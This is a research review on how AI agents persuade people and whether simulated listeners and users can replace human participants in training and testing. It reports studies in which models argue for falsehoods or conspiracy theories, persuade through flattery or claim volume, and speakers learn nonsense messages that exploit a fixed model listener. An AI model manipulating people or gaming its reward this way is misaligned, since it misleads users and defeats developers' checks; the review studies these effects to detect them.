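The truth advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about one percentage point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. Between those two levels, the chance of being persuaded fell from 82% to 60% for people who had been right, but only from 83% to 77% for people who had been wrong. However, people gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People are also more likely to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when the truth advantage almost disappears.

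Part of the truth advantage came from the adviser model. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it had to defend something false, especially the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9). It conceded in 54% of conversations when defending that claim. Without the few pooled conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage just missed statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so a safeguard that depends on models being bad at defending falsehoods may not last.

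This also matters if developers train an agent to have a large truth advantage. The agent could get one by arguing weakly whenever it believes its assigned position is false. That would be welcome, but it wouldn't protect the shop owner when the agent's own belief is wrong.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Both kinds of adviser had either a perfect or a mixed record, and everyone saw the right answers. Across all five conversations, including those where the two sides agreed from the start, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A perfect record made the model more persuasive in the fifth conversation but had no significant effect for human advisers (51% with a perfect record, 45% with a mixed one).

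In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The model's rates were 78% and 63%. If we put these rates into the formula for two equally accurate advisers, the human is the better adviser unless both are right more than about 70% of the time. Above that, the model's greater influence outweighs its smaller truth advantage. This comparison is tentative because the difference between the two truth advantages was not statistically significant.

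The human advisers did worst when defending false claims that they also believed were false. When assigned a position that contradicted their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the position was true and 26% if it was false. When the position matched their answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. People's larger truth advantage may therefore come as much from their difficulty in lying as from their listeners' judgement.

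All of these results come from short conversations in which participants had nothing at stake and got no reward for right answers. They might have been more careful with their own money or health. The advisers who gave false advice were also told to defend it, and honest errors may sound different. Still, the experiments measured influence and truth advantage separately, which most studies of AI advice don't do.

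### What moves people on political questions

A policy such as a higher tax has no answer key, so researchers can't calculate a truth advantage for the position itself, but they can check the factual claims a speaker makes in support of it.

In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation. They then used a model and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations.

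They also tested different persuasion strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point. Strategies that put more checkable claims into a conversation were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

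This seems to favour the view that people respond to information. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One method generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. The procedure doesn't reward accuracy, so it carries a similar risk to training on approval, which made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

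*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the role of information. It compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of this advantage depended on how much the AI could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it went from making about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters they had coached against it.

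Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The exact gap means little with so few groups, which also differed in other ways. But in separate analyses from the same study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so asking them whether a message was informative doesn't check its accuracy.

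Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade people more. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to address a person's particular concern, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. People respond to the reasons themselves in the first two explanations but only to their number in the third, in which case irrelevant claims might work as well as good ones. An experiment that varied the relevance of the claims while holding their number constant could help separate these explanations.

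Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An immediate change of opinion can therefore overstate a conversation's lasting effect, whether helpful or harmful.

### From opinions to actions

Agents' messages are usually meant to help people do something, so it matters whether a change of opinion predicts a change of behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with real petitions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models argued for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a petition on a separate website with their name and email address. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other,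 compared with a conversation about something neutral.

The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and a strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7.

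The data can't rule out a moderate relationship. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the interval is even wider. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the study shows that a researcher can't assume the message that changes opinions most will also change behaviour most.

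One reason may be that the two effects occurred largely in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. A message that gets a supporter to sign may have helped her do what she already wanted without teaching her anything. Measuring beliefs would miss that help. Counting signatures would include it, but would also count people who signed just to end the conversation.

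Facts may still influence action if they concern what the action will achieve. In the comparison with human experts, an AI instructed to explain what donations accomplish persuaded people to give 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence. The experiment tested no other AI strategy, so it can't show that the facts caused the increase.

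### The case that persuading with facts is help

The evidence most favourable to persuasion comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued against the theory, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons for believing it. The first experiment had 1,290 people in eight groups. Among the 333 who had the standard conversation, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

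Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what caused the fall:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
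| AI has to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic.

This is a serious argument for counting persuasion by facts as help. People changed their minds when they received relevant evidence, which is what we would hope a good teacher could achieve. The effect didn't require the AI to hide its purpose, make people like it or even try to persuade them.

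Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, so some of the other features may have small effects. The last version removed sources, details and reasoning together, so their separate effects are unknown. Shortening the replies cut the number of claims by about a third without weakening the effect, which fits poorly with the idea that more claims persuade better. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

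A larger problem is that the AI argued only against the theories. The experiments therefore show that facts and arguments persuade people, but not that true ones are more persuasive than invented ones. We need to know what happens when a model argues for the theories.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers prompted frontier models to mislead people, and the models increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. A change of belief after a conversation full of apparent evidence is therefore not enough to show that the conversation helped.

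The two directions weren't fully symmetrical, however. Arguing against a theory was more likely to change people's beliefs by a very large amount. It also had more effect on what people were willing to post or share, even when the model was at least as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. At least one model usually refused to argue for the theories. When people immediately received a correction of the AI's false claims, they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

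The correction result is encouraging because it suggests that people remain open to better evidence after an AI has misled them. But someone has to supply that evidence, and a person who asks one agent for advice and acts on it may never see it.

### Explanations written to persuade

Agents explain most of their advice, and the explanation can be better or worse than the advice itself. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations lead to better decisions. They gave 320 people descriptions of real individuals and asked them to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely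 persuasive explanation of it.

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people were right. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

Accuracy is a blunt measure here. If predictions are right 70% of the time, each extra percentage point of reliance on right predictions adds 0.7 points to accuracy, and each extra point of reliance on wrong ones subtracts 0.3. If reliance on both rose by five points, accuracy would rise by two points, which is probably too little for this experiment to detect. The explanations could therefore have made people less careful while accuracy appeared unchanged or even improved slightly.

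The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them. The exaggerated language may have put them off. Marusich and colleagues note that prompting for persuasiveness also produced manipulative wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a strong but honest argument.

### True beliefs gained by manipulation

A message can move people towards the truth by bad means. Suppose the payment company is at fault, but the shop owner keeps blaming the update. The agent tells her that someone with her technical instincts will surely see that the payment company is responsible. The flattery persuades her, and she now believes the truth without a good reason to.

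Persuasion, as usually defined in the research that Marusich and colleagues summarise, is intentional, doesn't involve coercion, and works through symbols, typically language. Both flattery and proof fit that definition, so it doesn't settle whether a persuasive message is help.

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defends veritism, the view that social practices should be judged by how far they lead people to true beliefs. On this view, the flattery did some good, because the owner replaced a false belief with a true one. But Goldman evaluates practices, and flattering people into agreement would spread the agent's mistakes as easily as its discoveries, so a veritist can object to the practice even when it produces a true belief. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery early in a conversation predicted that the adviser would succeed, but the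 researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the success.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. But he says true opinions are less stable than knowledge, because people easily lose them until they have reasoned out why they are true. A researcher could test this stability by waiting until the shop owner has accepted the diagnosis, then showing her a confident but mistaken forum post that blames the update. If she followed the evidence, she should be better able to explain why the post is wrong than if she only enjoyed the compliment.

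The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By that standard, the agent has manipulated the owner even if she ends up right and is grateful. A conversation that presents relevant evidence meets the standard much more easily, but it can still fail, because someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes may have no real chance to consider them.

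The philosopher Moti Gorin goes further and argues that a person can manipulate others while giving them only good reasons. In his view, the influence is manipulative if it isn't responsive to those reasons, so that the speaker would have used bad ones just as readily if they had worked. This objection applies directly to a model trained to send whichever reply is predicted to change opinions most. Every sentence in a conversation might be true, yet the model would have sent false ones if they had been predicted to change opinions more. A transcript can't show this, but researchers can partly test for it by giving the same model both true and false positions to defend.

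These positions conflict less if we separate whether one message helped from whether agents should communicate that way in general. Flattering the owner into accepting the right diagnosis may well have helped her that morning, since she stopped wasting time on the update. But training agents to flatter people is still a bad idea, because flattery works equally well when the diagnosis is wrong, and she would have reason to object if she found out how the agent had persuaded her.

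However, people can accept a belief on trust without being manipulated. People who followed the 90% adviser on every question would be right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the discerning listeners in the example above. Deferring to a reliable source can be the most sensible choice if the listener has good grounds for thinking it reliable. Calibrated wording can give her some of those grounds, but she also needs to find out how the advice turned out. An agent can help by telling the owner whether its first diagnosis was right once the payment company has confirmed the cause.

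## Can simulated listeners stand in for people?

The shop owner may learn when to trust her agent after only a handful of faults. Training the agent takes thousands of listeners, and no developer can find that many owners with broken payments and watch what each one does with a report.

Under all four views of help, someone has to pick the picture, make the forecast, take the test or rate the reply. People are usually too slow and expensive for a training run with 40,000 questions, like Band and colleagues', so much training and testing relies on a substitute for the human listener. This substitute may be a score for how closely a message resembles one a person wrote, a model listener that supplies the reward during training, or a model user that talks to a finished agent to test it.

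### Scoring messages by their resemblance to human writing

The easiest substitute for human listeners is a program that compares the message with reference texts people wrote for the same situation, without simulating a listener. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that the message and the references share. ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr work similarly. Shami, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *GROKE*, show the weakness of these scores with two directions, "Turn left at the bank" and "Turn right at the bank". Four of the five words match, but anyone who follows the wrong direction will get lost.

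Directions are a good test of these scores because it's easy to see whether a person arrived. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, had 37 people make 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through panoramic photographs of building interiors. Two neural networks, a program that filled in templates, and human writers supplied the directions. The researchers also made corrupted copies of the human ones. On the 340 routes that had directions of every kind, people reached the goal this often:

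| Source of the directions | People who reached the goal |
|---|---|
| People | 75.1% |
| People, with steps dropped, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| People, with direction words swapped | 58.9% |
| People, with objects and places swapped | 51.3% |
| Neural network (EnvDrop) | 47.7% |
| Templates | 43.6% |
| Neural network (Speaker-Follower) | 42.3% |

Directions from both networks did worse than human directions that a program had deliberately spoiled. The usual scores, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, would not have revealed this, because across nine sets of directions they failed to predict how well people found their way. A fifth score, SPICE, compares the objects, properties and relations that two texts mention. Averaged over many directions, it tracked a measure that combines arriving with taking a short route, though the evidence for arrival alone was inconclusive. SPICE was almost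 useless for individual directions too.

Those networks are long out of date, but developers still use the scores. In *VTInstructor*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write directions from video and rewarded it only for its BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr scores. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly train the system to get anyone to the goal, but they thought having a model follow the directions during training would take too much computation.

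### Letting a model follow the directions

Yang and colleagues did use a model follower to test the finished system. The follower reached the goal 63.3% of the time with VTInstructor's directions, 61.6% with human-written ones, and 48.6% with those from the best general-purpose model in the comparison. They caution that results from a single fixed follower can't establish that VTInstructor's directions are better than people's.

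When a fixed follower reaches the destination other than by a lucky guess, the directions contained enough information for at least one reader. Because the follower stays the same, any reliable difference between two sources must come from their directions, but it may reflect how well those directions suit this particular follower. VTInstructor had learned the style of the benchmark's human-written directions, while the general models saw only a few examples of it. A follower used to that style would find VTInstructor's directions easier. Three people also rated directions for 50 real videos and found VTInstructor's much easier to follow than GPT-5.4's (4.35 versus 2.29 out of 5), but they judged the text without walking the routes.

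The follower's results also show how unreliable a similarity score can be. GLM-4.6V's directions had more than twice the CIDEr score of Grok 4's (0.168 and 0.073), yet the follower arrived only 29.9% of the time with them, compared with 45.5% with Grok 4's. METEOR ranked these two correctly.

The available evidence on whether model followers agree with people is discouraging. In the 2021 study, the combined results of three followers had a rank correlation of about 0.22 with people's success on individual directions. If there were no ties, that would mean the followers picked the better of two directions about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they ranked whole sources of directions, they showed no reliable agreement with people. Zhao and colleagues point out that several of the sources, such as the templates, were written in styles unlike anything in the followers' training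 data.

A more capable follower may not solve this. Shami and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro follow directions on street-map data instead of photographs, so that it couldn't fail by misreading an image. This setup also can't test a direction like "turn at the house with the red door". They then asked people whether each of 100 directions was navigable. The follower succeeded with 74 and people approved 86, but the correlation between the two was only 0.29. These figures imply that people approved 18 of the 26 directions that the follower failed on, and that the follower succeeded with six of the 14 that people rejected. A developer who discarded every direction the follower failed on would mostly discard directions that people considered navigable.

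### How a speaker exploits its listener

A mediocre simulated listener does limited damage in a test, because its mistakes don't affect what the speaker wrote. But if the listener is used in training, the speaker learns to send messages that the listener misreads in the speaker's favour.

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, traced how this happens. In their referential game, the speaker had to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that the listener could pick it out. The listener had been trained beforehand on descriptions like "red circle" and was then kept fixed. Training minimised the speaker's loss, which was the negative log of the probability that the listener gave to the target picture.

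When the speaker could choose from only the 15 words in those descriptions, it succeeded in 90% of new games with its training listener and 80% with new listeners. The researchers then gave it the vocabulary of a language model, about 51,000 words and word fragments. It succeeded in 94% of new games with its training listener but only 36% with new listeners, where guessing would give 33%. Only about 1% of what it wrote came from the original 15 words.

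The listener was nearly certain of its choice every time, even though it had never seen most of this vocabulary and should have given each picture a probability of about one third. Suppose it gives 98% to one picture, more or less at random, whenever it receives nonsense. About a third of all nonsense messages will then point to the target, and each of them earns the speaker the same reward as "red circle" would. There are vastly more nonsense messages than sensible ones, so the speaker is likely to find one of these before a sensible one. This may also help explain why a speaker in the experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time with its partner and only 50% with people, although that partner was learning too.

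The remedy was to train many listeners separately, on different data, and average their probabilities. The listeners all pick the right target for "red circle", but their guesses differ for nonsense. With ten listeners that each guess independently, only one nonsense message in 59,049 would lead all ten to the target. For a typical nonsense message, the average probability is about one third, so the speaker's loss is 1.10 instead of 0.02, and training moves the speaker back towards real words. As Wang and colleagues added listeners, up to 30, the gap between training listeners and new ones closed.

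The method works only if the listeners make different mistakes. Making varied copies of a single listener by switching off random parts of its network took less computation but didn't help, probably because the copies shared that listener's tendencies. Even with 30 separate listeners, only about half of what the speaker wrote came from the original vocabulary. All the new listeners were models with the same kind of training, so the experiment shows that a speaker can avoid one model's quirks, but not that people would understand it.

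### Listeners that are too sure what a phrase means

A model listener can be too confident about what a phrase means to people, even when the message makes sense and the model has seen its wording before. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) measured this with a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70, the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3.

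The best models' guesses correlated with people's average guesses at above 0.9. But individual people's guesses varied a good deal, while the models' guesses clustered around a few values. A model like this can predict what a typical reader will think, but not how much readers will disagree.

That is a serious fault in a listener used to reward an agent during training. Suppose the agent writes that "the recent change" caused the payment failures. In this invented example, 60% of owners correctly take this to mean the software update, and the rest think of a setting they changed by hand. Writing "yesterday's software update" instead might raise the share who understand to 99%. But if a model listener already assigns the update a 98% probability, the same edit might raise that only to 99%, so an agent trained with the model would get almost no extra reward for making it.

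The game also showed how much testing on a model listener can overstate the quality of messages chosen to suit that model. The language model Qwen3 32B wrote 32 candidate clues for each target number, and the researchers favoured the clues that best helped the same model guess the number. The table shows how far listeners' average guesses were from the target, so lower is better.

| Listener | Model's clues, unselected | Model's clues, selected to suit the model | Clues by people |
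|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama3 70B | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

The selected clues look clearly better than people's when Qwen is the listener, but worse when people are. The human clues were also selected, each as the best of several according to other people's guesses. So each set of clues worked better for the kind of listener it had been selected to suit.

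Selection also helped people, but by 2.6 points rather than the 5.5 that Qwen's own guesses suggested. A developer could still have used Qwen's guesses to tell whether selection helped, but not how much it helped or whether the selected clues were as good as human-written ones. Guesses from Llama, which had no part in writing or selecting the clues, came closer to the human result but still overstated the gain. Selection here was only among 32 candidates, and training allows a speaker to adapt to its listener far more.

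Band and colleagues' surrogate reader is open to the same doubt.

### Simulated customers and real ones

When developers test a finished agent, they often have another language model play the user. In τ-bench, a common test of this kind, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The simulated customer receives a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and talks to the agent, which can look up and change orders. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers with people.

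Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first compared simulators with one another by keeping GPT-4o as the agent for 115 retail tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a nine-point difference that a developer would normally consider a substantial improvement if it appeared between two versions of an agent.

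They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each did four of 18 tasks. The simulated customers succeeded half the time on these tasks, and the Americans 45.2% of the time. These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the simulated customers had always failed, the Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where the simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, the Americans succeeded 39.0% of the time.

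To stop such errors from cancelling out, the researchers averaged the absolute gaps between simulated and human success at six difficulty levels. They call this average the calibration error, and for Americans it was 15.1 points. Part of it is probably due to chance rather than to a difference between the simulator and people, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have succeeded if the same simulator had been run again.

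That problem can't explain the differences between groups, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results:

| Group | Success with the agent | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

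The gap in success between the two American groups was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the 33.4% came from only 22 people. Because the researchers recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, the study can't isolate the effect of dialect. A developer who tested only with the simulator wouldn't have seen the gap.

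Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people, mostly English speakers in the US. The comparison used 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people did every task, which showed how much people differ from one another. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the top ones.

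The simulated customers made its job easier. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, where people often began with a vague request and left the agent to ask. They also complained less when things went wrong. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. (The counts of complaints come from word lists applied to whole conversations, so they don't show how customers reacted to any particular mistake.)

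Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons of behaviour, results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human did no better, apparently because they had trouble following the task instructions.

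Simulators can also mislead developers about why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations, and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the customer alone in 62.2%. Many of the failures with people involved misunderstandings or customers who followed only part of their instructions, and clearer messages from the agent might have prevented some of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would have spent more time on the agent's use of its tools and less on how it talks to people.

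Simulated customers also often rate the agent more favourably than people do. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

The verdicts of the program that checks the database also differed from people's. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Neither set of verdicts is clearly right. The program can't recognise a correct refusal or an acceptable alternative, and some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults, but a customer who can't see the database may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

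Rewriting the simulator's instructions doesn't easily fix these problems. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, its results came closer to those of African American, Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. It made some of the simulator's habits more human, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

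The human participants in both comparisons were also simulating users, because they were playing customers with invented problems. Someone who has really lost a parcel may be angrier, know more about the order, and be less willing to give up.

### What simulators are good for

Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulators, because they are fast, repeatable and suited to broad comparisons. In their study, testing one agent with three people per task took about 495 human conversations, while running each simulator once on every task produces 5,115 conversations.

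Because simulated conversations are repeatable, a developer can also rerun one with a single message changed, as Lowe and colleagues did with their networks. The comparison measures the effect of that change exactly, but only on the simulator.

A simulator can also get the results roughly right without behaving much like a person. In the larger study, the calibration error was 0.096 for GPT-4o as a customer and 0.081 between groups of people, even though GPT-4o's style of communication was among the least human. (This measure averages over tasks of similar difficulty, so it can still hide disagreements about individual tasks.)

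A simulator can be useful for comparing agents even if its success rates are inaccurate. If it makes every agent look ten points better, it will still rank them correctly. Neither study directly tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, since each compared people with simulators using one main agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second agent, but only to check whether their ranking of simulators would hold, which it largely did.

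Simulated listeners are probably less reliable for comparing agents that communicate differently. Suppose one agent asks for missing details and succeeds with 70% of real customers, while another guesses and succeeds with 55%. If a simulated customer gives every detail in its first message, both agents might reach 78%, and the developer would have no reason to prefer the one that asks. The same simulator could still be adequate for comparing two agents that communicate alike but use their tools differently. CollabLLM partly avoids this problem because its simulated user is vague at the start of the conversation.

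### Checking a simulator against people

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another, so developers have to check it for the use they have in mind. Zhou and colleagues recommend human checks on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Combined with what the other experiments found, their advice suggests this procedure:

1. **Write down the claim.** "Version B gets more customers their refund than version A" needs a different check from "customers understand why version B refused".
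2. **Collect human conversations.** The participants should resemble the expected users in language, age and expertise, and some should talk to each version of the agent. Use some of the conversations to improve the simulator and keep the rest for testing it, with different people and tasks in each part.
3. **Compare behaviour, results and ratings separately.** An average can hide a simulator that matches people's success rate while asking different questions. The standard should be how much one group of people differs from another, because no simulator can match all of them.
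4. **Check the ranking.** Include versions that differ in the way the claim is about, and see whether people and the simulator prefer the same one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, a researcher needs about 350 human conversations with each version.
5. **Look at groups of people.** A simulator that fits the average user may fit some users badly, as the calibration errors for the two American dialects show.
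6. **Check again after training.** If the simulator supplied the reward, earlier agreement with people is no longer good evidence, because the agent has since been looking for messages that this simulator likes.

To check whether an agent is exploiting the model listener it trains with, developers can keep a few other model listeners out of training and compare their scores with the training listener's. If the training listener's score keeps rising while the others' stay flat, the agent is probably exploiting it. This check is easy to run continuously, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models share, such as overconfidence about what a phrase means. To find shared mistakes, developers need to test the agent's messages on new human listeners at intervals during training.

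### Conclusions that still need people

Some questions about messages can be answered without human participants. A model reader can check whether a report mentions a remaining risk, as Xu and colleagues' reader did, and a test with a simulated customer can show that an agent crashes when someone changes their mind. Both are good ways to find faults before people encounter them.

Showing that messages improved people's understanding requires testing people. A model listener may already contain the information the message is supposed to teach, and it processes every line, whereas the shop owner may stop reading after the first sentence. How much she remembers next month, and whether she can then manage alone, depends on her memory and on what else she has to do. These experiments give no evidence that a model can predict either outcome.

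Studies of trust and persuasion also need human participants. The simulated customers were unusually agreeable, so they may not show how readily people give up a right answer under pressure. Claims about a particular group need to be tested with members of that group, and claims that users are satisfied need to be based on the users' own ratings.

Developers may reasonably accept evidence from simulated listeners when choosing which of 20 prompts to try next, since a wrong choice does little harm. Before telling shop owners that the agent's reports will help them make better decisions, developers need to test the reports on shop owners.
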